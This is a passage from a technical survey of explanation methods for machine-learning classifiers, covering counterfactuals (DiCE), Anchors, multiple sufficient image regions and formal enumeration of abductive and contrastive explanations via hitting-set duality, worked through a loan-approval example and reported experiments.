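Mothilal and colleagues also simulated a person learning from the examples. They gave a simple program the instance and its counterfactuals, and it classified new cases by copying the label of the nearest example. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, it scored 0.44 out of 1 at recognising nearby cases of the other class, compared with 0.19 for LIME. But on most of the datasets, counterfactuals generated without the diversity term did about as well as DiCE's. The simulation therefore supports showing people counterfactuals more than it supports making the counterfactuals diverse. The researchers left experiments with real people to future work.

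DiCE can also produce more invalid counterfactuals on harder data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that at least 96% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on three datasets, regardless of how many were requested. On hospital triage data, the valid share fell from 99% to 68% as the number requested rose.

### Keeping the alternatives realistic

A counterfactual can be valid and still describe an impossible person. Over a third of the DiCE counterfactuals that changed someone's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) address this in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* with rules about which combinations of values can occur, and they extract many of these rules from the data.

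One of their examples is a one-bedroom Manhattan flat that a model values at under a million dollars. DiCE offered three alternatives that the model would value above a million. One had six bedrooms, although a rule for that dataset limits Manhattan homes to four. The new method uses a constraint solver to move each DiCE suggestion to the nearest case that satisfies the rules, then runs the model again. If the model no longer assigns the moved case to the other class, the method starts another round from that case.

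On four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, and none of the new method's did. Diversity was within 2% of DiCE's on three datasets and about 7% lower on the housing data. The main drawback was speed, as the new method took up to 10.5 times as long as DiCE. The test was small, with ten instances per dataset, and "unrealistic" overstates some of the failures. A flat with one bedroom and 1,750 square feet broke a rule because the data included smaller flats with more bedrooms and bathrooms, but a one-bedroom loft could be that large.

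Asael and colleagues also require each new case from the solver to differ substantially from every earlier one in at least two features. On the housing data, this raised the determinant from 0.714 to 0.913. This rule suits an officer who asks for one more explanation, because it keeps the earlier ones. DiCE optimises its set as a whole, so when asked for three counterfactuals, it may replace the two it gave before.

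These counterfactuals, however varied, all answer one kind of question. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing tools produce the same type, which gives new values that would have changed this one decision. An officer might instead want to know which of the applicant's facts the decision depended on, meaning that changing them to any other values would reverse it. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give such an answer, because for some predictions none exists.

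### Anchors

An anchor is a rule, such as "high income and no past defaults", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Its precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as the instance:

$$\text{Precision}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z} \sim D(\cdot \mid r)}\big[\mathbf{1}[\kappa(\mathbf{z}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})]\big]$$

Here $D(\cdot \mid r)$ is a distribution over variations of the instance that satisfy rule $r$. The rule's coverage is the size of the input region where it applies. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output of the Anchors method as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision with high probability.

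*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced an early version of the idea, explains why the method offers high probability rather than certainty. Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for an arbitrary model, and the number of possible rules grows combinatorially with the number of conditions. The method instead estimates precision by sampling, which takes little computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, 738 samples are enough to estimate one rule's precision to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features the model has.

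The search is a beam search, which builds rules one condition at a time. In each round, it adds a condition to each of the best few candidates and keeps the best results. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation then prefers the shortest rule because short rules tend to have large coverage.

Suppose the tool explains the loan approval, requires a precision of 0.95, and keeps two candidates per round. Under the assumptions of the SHAP calculation, a rule's precision is the approval rate from that calculation: 3/4 for income, 5/8 each for no defaults and employment, and 1/2 for savings. The search keeps income and, say, no defaults. In the second round, "income and no defaults" and "income and employment" both have a precision of 1, and every other pair has 3/4.

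By default, the tool prints only one of these two rules. The choice between them is arbitrary because they have the same length and coverage. An officer who rejects the printed rule never learns that the search had already found another. A developer could easily change the tool to print every successful candidate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, also describes the search as extending several candidates at once.

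Even with that change, the search would not find "no defaults, employment and savings". To find it, the search would have to continue after its first success and keep a pair with a precision of only 3/4, which a beam of two discards.

Both successful rules in this small example happen to be sufficient. But in general, a rule with a precision of 0.96 passes even though one in 25 matching applicants would be refused. Many anchors failed the check in *Eliminating The Impossible*.

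### Several sufficient regions in one image

A picture of a bird may show a beak, a wing and a tail, any of which could be enough for a classifier to recognise the bird. Methods for finding such regions hide the rest of the image behind a mask, such as black, a blur or average values, and check whether the classifier gives the same answer. A region that passes is sufficient for that mask, but not necessarily for other values of the hidden features.

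*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for images, text and DNA sequences. The method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the model's score the least. After masking them all, it restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold for the decision. The restored features are the first "sufficient input subset". The method then masks that subset permanently and repeats the process on the remaining features until they can no longer bring the score up to the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words that each supported a positive prediction about the beer's aroma.

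The choice of mask can change the results completely. Carter and colleagues prefer to replace a hidden feature with its average. If half of all loan applicants have each of the four facts, a hidden fact counts for half its points. High income then scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 with everything else hidden, so the method returns income as sufficient by itself. It next returns no defaults and then employment, each with a score of exactly 5. The officer gets three answers, all of them false as claims about sufficiency. For example, an applicant with a high income and none of the other facts has only 3 points.

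With a mask that sets hidden facts to "no", the method returns a correct pair, such as income and no defaults. It then stops, because employment and savings add up to only 3. It cannot find the other two explanations because each shares a feature with the first, and the method allows no overlap. Carter and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the computation manageable and the number of subsets small.

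Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, allow some overlap. They divide each image into 49 patches and use beam search to find small groups of patches that keep at least 90% of the model's original confidence when the rest of the image is masked. They then pick three groups that overlap as little as possible and display these in a "structured attention graph", which also shows how the confidence falls as patches are removed one by one.

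On 50,000 images, they report an average of about two explanations per image when explanations may not overlap and about five when two may share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which the widest search found only one explanation for 79% of images when no overlap was allowed and for 59% when one shared patch was allowed. Based on the breakdown, a second explanation seems common but far from universal.

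Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, dropped the fixed grid. Their tool, MULTEX, first estimates each pixel's responsibility for the classification. In theory, this is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest set containing that pixel which makes up a cause of the result. (In the loan example, every fact has a responsibility of 1/2, because the smallest contrastive explanation containing it has two members.)

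MULTEX then places a circular "searchlight" at a random spot and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the classifier doesn't return the original label, MULTEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, moves it towards pixels with more responsibility. Once the classifier returns the label, MULTEX removes unnecessary pixels. After several searches, it keeps the largest group of regions that overlap by no more than a chosen amount.

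The table below shows how many non-overlapping regions the two image tools found when Chockler and colleagues ran them on the same 3,923 images with the same classifier.

| Regions found | MULTEX, any confidence | MULTEX, at least 90% of original confidence | Structured attention graphs, 90% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 | 2,757 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 | 733 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 | 246 |
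| 4 | 974 | 135 | 103 |
| 5 | 571 | 30 | 42 |
| 6 or more | 309 | 1 | 42 |

MULTEX found more than one region in 92% of the images when any confidence was enough, but in only 48% at the stricter setting. The number of explanations an image has therefore depends on what counts as sufficient. At the 90% setting, the search by Shitole and colleagues found more than one region in 30% of images, and about 6% of its regions supported a label other than the classifier's top prediction.

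### Do several explanations help people?

Shitole and colleagues provide the best evidence. They showed 60 engineering students ten images each, with either a structured attention graph or a heatmap from one of two standard methods. For each image, the students saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which one the classifier would score higher. Students with graphs got an average of 8.6 out of ten right, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the two heatmap methods and 5 expected from guessing. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was not true of students with heatmaps.

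Forty more students used reduced versions of the graphs. One version showed the three explanations without the graph beneath them, and students who used it did significantly worse than those who used the full graphs. So some of the benefit came from seeing what happens when a patch disappears, not just from having three explanations. The full graphs also took longer to read than heatmaps.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the same group, notes that the task used images with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is weakest. The students were also predicting a model's behaviour, and none had rejected an explanation and asked for a better one. The study therefore supports showing several explanations together but provides little evidence about offering them in sequence. Chockler and colleagues did not run a user study.

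### How the searches fare on the five tests

Counterfactuals are easier to check for correctness than anchors or image regions. Running the model once confirms whether a counterfactual gets the other class, so a tool can discard failures before the officer sees them. An anchor or an image region is a claim about many inputs, and the search checks only some of them.

All these methods can limit repeats, but only if they include an explicit mechanism for doing so. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) replaced its mechanism for producing varied images with simple randomisation, and its diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4. If a rule against overlap is too strict, however, it can exclude correct explanations, as it does with two in the loan example.

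The searches fail the third test because finding no more explanations does not prove that none remain. Shitole and colleagues' most restricted search found only one non-overlapping explanation in 87% of images. That share fell to 84% with a beam search that kept three candidates, and to 79% with one that kept fifteen. The narrower searches had therefore missed a second explanation in some images, and nobody knows how many more a still wider search would find.

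MULTEX breaks ties between equally large groups of regions by choosing the group with the smallest total area, while DiCE's loss does not rank the members of its set. These are reasonable defaults for ordering explanations, but neither uses the officer's reason for rejecting the first explanation.

The methods do best on waiting time, because the user can cap the number of steps. MULTEX took about 15 seconds per image. The widest beam search took about 28 seconds on average, although the time varied a lot from image to image.

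### Does it matter that the list is incomplete?

Defenders of these searches can argue that a complete list of explanations would be useless, and that if a person reads at most three, a guarantee about the fourth has little value. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with $n$ parts can have as many as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ explanations, which is about 63 trillion for 49 patches. Shitole and colleagues show only three to avoid overwhelming people. Mothilal and colleagues worry about "choice overload", and their simulated learner improved so quickly that they suggest two counterfactuals may be enough.

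This is a good argument against listing every explanation, but it is less convincing when an officer has turned down three because they all mention income. The officer now wants to know whether any explanation leaves income out, which is a single yes-or-no question. A search may find such an explanation, but if it doesn't, the officer cannot tell whether to keep asking or take the matter up with whoever runs the model.

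It also matters who picks the three answers, because a customer who receives three varied counterfactuals cannot know what a fourth would have shown. Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning about selective explanations applies here too. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that when a bank and its customer have opposing interests, tools like LIME, SHAP and DiCE allow so many explanations that the bank could choose the ones that suit it without anyone noticing.

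People who are debugging a model have no such conflict, and a few unproven explanations can be enough for them. Chockler and colleagues describe a photograph that a classifier labelled "tennis racket". Two of the regions that MULTEX found included part of the racket. A third showed only the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident about the shorts than about either piece of racket. A developer would have missed this error by stopping at the first explanation, but did not need proof that the list was complete to see it.

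## Formal enumeration: proven alternatives, one after another

If a search finds no explanation that leaves income out, the officer can't be sure that none exists. Formal enumeration proves that each explanation it finds is correct and, once it has listed them all, that there are no others.

Supporters of formal enumeration start from the fact that a prediction can have many correct explanations. The loan approval has three abductive explanations, and the classifier gives no basis for calling one of them the real reason. Marques-Silva, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Cooper developed many of the algorithms for computing such explanations, while Darwiche and Marquis have studied how to represent classifiers so that questions about them are easier to answer. All of them treat an explanation as a provable property of the model, so a method should be able to produce every set of features that has the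 property and prove that it does.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, argue that enumeration gives a decision maker a better understanding of the reasons for a prediction. They also make the stronger claim that formal methods are the only viable way to explain decisions in high-risk settings. Part of their evidence is that unproven explanations also fit cases that the model decided differently, up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. They add that a bank should be able to use an explanation method to find out whether gender appears in any explanation of a refused loan. A complete list answers this question, while a single explanation without gender leaves open whether another includes it.

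### From faulty devices to loan approvals

The theory behind enumeration is older than the problem of explaining classifiers. In 1987, Raymond Reiter published a theory of diagnosis, or how to work out what is broken in a device from a description of how it should behave.

Suppose two lamps share a battery and neither lights up. Because the first lamp is dark, the battery and the first bulb can't both be working. The same is true of the battery and the second bulb. Each of these pairs is a conflict, a set of parts that can't all be working. A diagnosis is a set of faulty parts that accounts for everything observed, with no part included needlessly. Here the two possible diagnoses are a dead battery and two dead bulbs. Each diagnosis is a hitting set of the conflicts because it includes at least one part from every conflict. It is minimal because removing any part would mean it was no longer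 a hitting set. Reiter showed that this relationship between diagnoses and conflicts holds in general.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to classifiers in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. The applicant's four facts contradict the false assumption that the classifier refuses this applicant, just as two dark lamps contradict the assumption that every part works. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that is inconsistent with a refusal, so it corresponds to a conflict. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that one would have to give up before a refusal became possible, so it corresponds to a diagnosis. The abductive explanations of a prediction are therefore the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, a relationship called hitting-set duality. According to Ignatiev and colleagues,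 this duality made possible the first algorithm for enumerating abductive explanations.

The proof divides the features into two groups, holds one group at the applicant's values and lets the other vary freely. If the prediction never changes, the held group is sufficient. Otherwise, some combination of values in the free group changes the prediction. Exactly one of these is true for any division.

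Every sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If the two had no feature in common, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the prediction while the whole sufficient set stayed fixed, so the set would not be sufficient. Every sufficient set is therefore a hitting set of the contrastive explanations. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, changing the features outside it can change the prediction, so those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets, and the abductive explanations are the minimal ones. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

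The loan example has four contrastive explanations: {income, no defaults}, {income, employment}, {income, savings} and {employment, no defaults}. A hitting set that contains income shares a feature with the first three, so it needs only employment or no defaults to hit the fourth. A hitting set without income must contain employment, savings and no defaults to hit the first three, and it then also hits the fourth. There are therefore three minimal hitting sets, which are the three abductive explanations.

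The contrastive explanations can also be derived from the abductive ones. Income hits two of the three abductive explanations, and adding "no defaults", employment or savings hits the third, which gives three contrastive explanations. The fourth leaves out income, so it needs both "no defaults" and employment.

The theorem also applies to classifiers that don't add up points. A poster by Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues about their paper uses a list of rules with five features, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. If features 1 and 2 both equal 1, the classifier predicts the first class. Otherwise, it predicts the first class if feature 3 equals 1 and the second class if it doesn't. When all five features equal 1, the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3}. Changing the prediction requires changing feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 3}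 and {2, 3}. Features 4 and 5 don't appear in any of these explanations.

Duality is useful when an officer objects to a particular feature. If changing that feature alone can change the prediction, the feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so they all contain this one, and the officer can stop asking for one that doesn't. In the loan example, no single change leads to a refusal, so each of the four features is missing from at least one abductive explanation.

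When there are more than two classes, duality depends on which changes of prediction the contrastive explanations cover. Suppose the bank's classifier could also refer an application to a specialist. Duality applies to contrastive explanations that cover any change from "approve", but not to those that answer only "why not refuse?", because a set of facts that rules out refusal may still allow a referral. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) also extends duality to models that predict a number, such as a price. The user chooses how much the output may move before it counts as a different prediction, and the definitions then work as before.

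### How to find one explanation

A simple way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every feature held at the instance's value and try to free them one at a time. After freeing a feature, the procedure runs a sufficiency test on the features still held. The feature stays free if they are sufficient and is held again if they aren't. Once every feature has been tried, the features still held are an abductive explanation.

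The result is minimal even though the procedure never rechecks a feature it decided to hold. When it made that decision, the held set was not sufficient without the feature. Later steps only removed features from the held set, and removing features from an insufficient set can't make it sufficient.

The order of the features determines which explanation appears. The following table shows three runs for the loan applicant. A set is sufficient when its weights add up to at least 5.

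| Order of attempts | Weight left after freeing each feature | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| income, no defaults, employment, savings | 5, free; 3, hold; 3, hold; 4, hold | no defaults, employment, savings |
| savings, employment, no defaults, income | 7, free; 5, free; 3, hold; 2, hold | income, no defaults |
| savings, no defaults, employment, income | 7, free; 5, free; 3, hold; 2, hold | income, employment |

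The procedure will find any given abductive explanation if it tries the features outside that explanation first. But trying different orders is a poor way to enumerate explanations, because many orders lead to the same one. Four features have 24 possible orders, of which six lead to the explanation without income and nine lead to each of the other two. Running all 24 would therefore produce only three explanations, and twenty features would have more than two quintillion orders to run.

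How to carry out a sufficiency test depends on the model. For most models, the researcher first translates the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints. A solver then looks for an input $\mathbf{x}$ that satisfies

$$\Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$$

The solver searches for someone who matches the applicant on the set $\mathcal{X}$ but gets a different decision. If it finds one, that person is a counterexample. If it proves none exists, $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient.

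Some classifiers need no translation, including the loan classifier, which is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class. Marques-Silva and colleagues run such a classifier twice per test, once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between. This works even for a black-box classifier, as long as it is known to be monotonic.

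The basic procedure takes one sufficiency test per feature. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the number of checks as linear in the number of features. Finding an explanation with the fewest possible features is harder, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that experiments have not found such explanations to be much shorter. They also report that engineers used the procedure in the early 1990s to find contradictory constraints in optimisation problems. Some authors see the same idea in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* from 1843.

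Reversing the procedure finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each fixed only if the prediction can still change. Ignatiev and colleagues note that faster methods can find one contrastive explanation with as few solver calls as the logarithm of the number of features, whereas every known method for an abductive explanation needs a linear number in the worst case.

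### How to find the rest

The procedure must record the explanations it has already found so that it can produce a different one each time. Most formal enumeration uses a version of MARCO, an algorithm that Liffiton, Previti, Malik and Marques-Silva published in 2016 for analysing contradictory sets of constraints. MARCO keeps this record in a SAT solver, a program that either finds yes/no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, called clauses, or proves that none exist.

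The version by Marques-Silva and colleagues has one variable $u_i$ for each feature. If $u_i = 1$, the feature is free, and if $u_i = 0$, it is held. At first there are no clauses, so the solver can propose any combination. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver proposes which features to free and which to hold, in a way that satisfies all the clauses so far.
2. A sufficiency test checks whether the held features are sufficient.
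3. If they are, the held set contains an abductive explanation $\mathcal{X}$. The procedure finds it by freeing more features, reports it, and adds the clause $\bigvee_{i \in \mathcal{X}} u_i$, which requires every later proposal to free at least one feature in $\mathcal{X}$.
4. If they aren't, the free set contains a contrastive explanation $\mathcal{Y}$. The procedure finds it by holding more features, reports it, and adds the clause $\bigvee_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \neg u_i$, which requires every later proposal to hold at least one feature in $\mathcal{Y}$.

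The algorithm stops when the solver proves that no proposal can satisfy all the clauses.

This table traces the algorithm on the loan example. The solver can return any proposal the clauses allow, so another run could find the explanations in a different order.

| Solver call | Features the solver frees | Weight of held features | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | employment | 6, sufficient | abductive: income, no defaults | free income or no defaults |
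| 2 | income, no defaults | 3, not sufficient | contrastive: income, no defaults | hold income or no defaults |
| 3 | no defaults | 6, sufficient | abductive: income, employment | free income or employment |
| 4 | no defaults, employment | 4, not sufficient | contrastive: no defaults, employment | hold no defaults or employment |
| 5 | income, employment | 3, not sufficient | contrastive: income, employment | hold income or employment |
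| 6 | income | 5, sufficient | abductive: no defaults, employment, savings | free no defaults, employment or savings |
| 7 | income, savings | 4, not sufficient | contrastive: income, savings | hold income or savings |
| 8 | no proposal possible | – | none left | – |

A reader can check the eighth call by hand. If income is free, the clauses from calls 2, 5 and 7 require the other three features to be held, but the clause from call 6 requires one of them to be free. If income is held, the clauses from calls 1 and 3 require both "no defaults" and employment to be free, which the clause from call 4 forbids. Both cases fail, so there is nothing left to propose.

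Every run on this example takes eight solver calls, one for each of the seven explanations and one to prove that the list is complete. In general, the number of calls is one more than the total number of abductive and contrastive explanations.

The clauses rule out repeats. Once the algorithm has reported "income and no defaults", every new proposal frees at least one of those two features. Shrinking a sufficient proposal only frees more features, so it can't produce that explanation again.

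Because of duality, the clauses also never rule out an explanation that the algorithm has yet to find. Suppose a proposal contains exactly the features of a missing abductive explanation. It satisfies the clause for each abductive explanation already reported, because one minimal set can't contain another, and the clause for each contrastive explanation, because an abductive explanation shares a feature with every one of them. A similar argument covers missing contrastive explanations. The solver can therefore find a proposal as long as any explanation is missing, so when it can't find one, the list is complete.

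The loan example is too small to need this algorithm. The run in the table uses 24 sufficiency tests, while testing every subset of the features would take only 16. The algorithm is more useful for models with many features. Twenty features have over a million subsets, but the algorithm never needs more than 21 tests per explanation.

An officer who wants only abductive explanations may have to wait while the algorithm finds contrastive ones. In the table, the algorithm finds one contrastive explanation between the first and second abductive explanations, and two between the second and third. After the officer rejects the third, it finds another contrastive explanation before it can report that no abductive ones are left. Larger models may produce many more contrastive explanations in a row. A tool could show these to the officer, since some officers would like to know what could have led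 to a refusal, but they do not provide another reason to approve, which is what the officer requested.

Ignatiev and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no known way to enumerate abductive explanations directly for models in general. Contrastive explanations are easier to enumerate, because an algorithm can find one, block it and search for another without producing any abductive explanations.

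Their own algorithm instead always proposes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. If this set is sufficient, it is an abductive explanation and needs no shrinking. Otherwise, the test leads to a new contrastive explanation. When the solver always chooses a smallest hitting set, the abductive explanations come out in order of size, but the first one may take longer. In the loan example, the algorithm has to find at least two contrastive explanations before it can produce an abductive one.

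### How long complete enumeration took in 2020

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their algorithm on models trained with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees and adds up their outputs. Each model had 50 trees per class with a depth of 3. The researchers report that using more or deeper trees did not make the models much more accurate. They enumerated every abductive explanation for each of 17,811 instances in six datasets, and this also produced the contrastive explanations.

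| Dataset | What the model predicts | Average number of abductive explanations | Average number of features in each | Average number of contrastive explanations | Average time for all (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | whether a loan will go bad | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Compas | risk of reoffending | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spambase | whether an email is spam | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 23.1 |
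| Adult | income above $50,000 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Recidivism | reoffending after prison | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| German | good or bad credit risk | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 16.9 | 193.0 |

An officer would have very different experiences with the two lending datasets. With the Lending model, the full list usually has one or two short explanations and arrives almost at once. With the German model, it has about 59 explanations on average, each with seven or eight features, and one instance took more than three minutes. Ignatiev and colleagues say the average times range from a fraction of a second to a couple of seconds, which is true of the other five datasets but not of German.

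An officer will seldom want all 59 explanations, so the time for a complete list overstates the wait for the next one. The average is about 0.3 seconds per abductive explanation (16.9 seconds divided by 59.2). But the experiment measured only total times, so a particular explanation or the final proof could have taken much longer. The results show that complete enumeration was possible for models of this size, but they don't establish a limit on the wait for the next explanation.

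To keep the Spambase task manageable, the researchers reduced each email to the ten most influential words according to another model. The explanations for this task are therefore proofs about a classifier that was given only those ten words.

Even an incomplete enumeration can be informative. In a separate experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones and listed the first 2,000 contrastive explanations for an image, starting with the smallest. For one real picture of a 6, changing any one of several pixels, some of them at the edge, could make the model classify it as fake. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had apparently learned to use them as a clue. By duality, every abductive explanation for that picture must include every pixel that can change the prediction by itself.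 Someone who finds one of these edge pixels an absurd reason can therefore learn, without a complete list, that all the other abductive explanations include it too.

### Monotonic classifiers and the comparison with Anchor

In their 2021 study, Marques-Silva and colleagues used MonoXP, which implements their algorithms for monotonic classifiers. They first measured how much time enumeration adds beyond running the classifier. One test used a neural network, its predictions made monotonic by a method called COMET, on data about cars' fuel consumption. The other used monoboost, which combines many rules, on a set of diabetes cases.

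Finding all the explanations took an average of 105.92 seconds for a car and 16.36 seconds for a diabetes case. Running the classifiers took 99.99% and 99.54% of that time, while the SAT solver and the rest of the algorithm added less than a tenth of a second in both tests. This helps to answer the concern that SAT problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, at least for lists as short as these, which averaged about two explanations per car and nine per diabetes case. But even with efficient enumeration, an officer using a slow model would still have to wait for the explanations.

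A second experiment compared MonoXP with Anchor. It used the diabetes cases again, along with a decision tree that predicts firms' risk of bankruptcy.

| | Bankruptcy risk | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 39 | 69 |
| Average classifier runs, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Average classifier runs per explanation, MonoXP | 24 | 16 |
| Average time, Anchor | 0.11 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Average time per explanation, MonoXP | 0.009 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
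| Average features per explanation, Anchor | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Average features per explanation, MonoXP | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Instances where Anchor's rule fails somewhere | 64.1% | 18.8% |

For 25 of the 39 firms and 13 of the 69 diabetes cases, at least one possible input satisfied Anchor's rule but received a different prediction. MonoXP's explanations had no such exceptions and were about the same length. They also took less time, so the usual argument for sampling, that proof is too slow, did not hold for these classifiers.

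The result is weaker evidence against Anchor than it looks, because Anchor's rules are meant only to have high precision, and the experiment did not measure how often they failed. Monotonic classifiers also suit formal methods unusually well, since two runs of the model are enough for a proof.

The bankruptcy data also show that there may be few explanations to enumerate. MonoXP found an average of 1.03 abductive explanations per firm, which works out to 40 explanations for 39 firms. Only one firm had a second explanation. For the other 38, an analyst who rejected the first explanation would have learned that there was no alternative. That is still useful to know, and Anchor cannot establish it.

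### What the proofs cover

A formal explanation can be longer than necessary because it must hold even for combinations of facts that never occur. Suppose everyone without past defaults also had savings. Then "no defaults and long employment" would be enough for approval, because every such applicant would also get the point for savings. Without this constraint, the algorithm includes savings in the explanation too. Marques-Silva (2024) describes work that infers such constraints from data and uses them when computing explanations. The explanations then depend on the constraints being true.

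A proof is also only as reliable as the solver's description of the model. In the experiment with handwritten digits, for example, the researchers converted XGBoost's scores to whole numbers and kept five digits of precision, so strictly speaking the proofs apply to the rounded model. Errors in the translation or the solver could also produce a false proof. Marques-Silva lists independent certification of explanations as a subject for future research and notes that the first work on it dealt with monotonic classifiers.

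### Progress since the early experiments

The tools have improved since the experiments from 2020 and 2021. Ignatiev and colleagues used a general solver for logic and arithmetic to test their XGBoost models. Later tools for such models use MaxSAT solvers, which find the best solution to a set of logical conditions rather than any solution, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report significantly better performance. For random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the prediction, researchers found a way to express the whole model in yes/no logic. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, finding one abductive explanation this way was faster than finding an unproven rule with Anchor, even for large forests. Finding abductive explanations for neural networks remained much harder.

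Most of this progress is in finding a single explanation. It should also speed up enumeration, which repeats the same kind of test many times, but it does not reduce the number of explanations. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey still describes MARCO as the basis of enumeration for most kinds of model, and gives no times for listing every explanation that could be compared with the 2020 results.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a form of logic programming whose solvers can list all the solutions to a problem. The same program can therefore produce several types of explanation for decision trees and models made of many trees. The results for complete lists include only the instances where the computation finished, so they leave out the slowest cases, where an officer would wait longest for another explanation.

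## What the second, third and hundredth explanation cost

If an officer rejects a proven explanation, finding a second one takes at most about twice as many sufficiency tests as finding the first. Later explanations can take far more work, depending on the kind of model and on how many explanations the prediction has.

### Why the second explanation is cheap

Suppose a method has found an abductive explanation $\mathcal{X}$ and the officer rejects it. Another one exists exactly when the method can free some feature in $\mathcal{X}$, hold all the other features and still have a sufficient set:

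$$\text{another explanation exists} \iff \exists t \in \mathcal{X}: \mathcal{F} \setminus \{t\} \text{ is sufficient}$$

If $\mathcal{F} \setminus \{t\}$ is sufficient, the method can shrink it to an abductive explanation, which is new because it lacks $t$. Conversely, suppose there is a second explanation $\mathcal{X}'$. It can't contain all of $\mathcal{X}$, because then some of its features would be unnecessary. So it lacks some feature $t$ of $\mathcal{X}$, and $\mathcal{F} \setminus \{t\}$ contains all of $\mathcal{X}'$. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so $\mathcal{F} \setminus \{t\}$ is sufficient.

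The method therefore needs at most one test for each feature in $\mathcal{X}$ to determine whether a second explanation exists. If one does, shrinking takes at most $m - 1$ more tests, compared with $m$ for the first explanation.

A third explanation has to differ from both of the first two. In general, another explanation exists exactly when the method can free at least one feature from each earlier explanation and the remaining features still form a sufficient set. The table shows the smallest sets of features that the method can free to do this for the loan applicant.

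| Explanations so far | Smallest sets to free | Weight left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, no defaults | income; or no defaults | 5; 6 | another exists |
| the above, and income, employment | income; or no defaults and employment | 5; 4 | another exists |
| the above, and no defaults, employment, savings | income and no defaults; income and employment; income and savings; or no defaults and employment | 3; 3; 4; 4 | none left |

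The number of combinations can grow quickly. If every explanation has eight features, there are eight ways to pick a feature to free after the first explanation, up to 64 ways to pick one from each after the second, and up to about 1.1 billion after the tenth. The enumeration algorithm uses a SAT solver to find a suitable combination without trying them all, but the search can still take exponential time in the worst case.

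When explanations share features, there are fewer distinct ways to pick one feature from each. Picking one from each of the three loan explanations gives twelve combinations, but only the four sets in the last row matter, because every other choice contains at least one of them. These four are the contrastive explanations. By duality, the sets that matter are always the contrastive explanations when the list is complete. For the German credit data, the complete lists averaged 59 explanations and left an average of only 67 sets to rule out. But there can be more sets to consider partway through a list than at the end, so a small final count doesn't guarantee a quick search.

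### A long list of easy answers

Suppose a bank runs 21 yes/no checks on each application and approves it if at least 11 come out "yes". An applicant passes all 21. Any 11 checks guarantee approval and no 10 do, so the number of abductive explanations is

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

No prediction from 21 features can have more explanations than this one. But detecting a second explanation takes only one test, because freeing any single check leaves 20, which is still enough. The hundredth is no harder to find, since any set of 11 checks that the officer hasn't yet seen will do.

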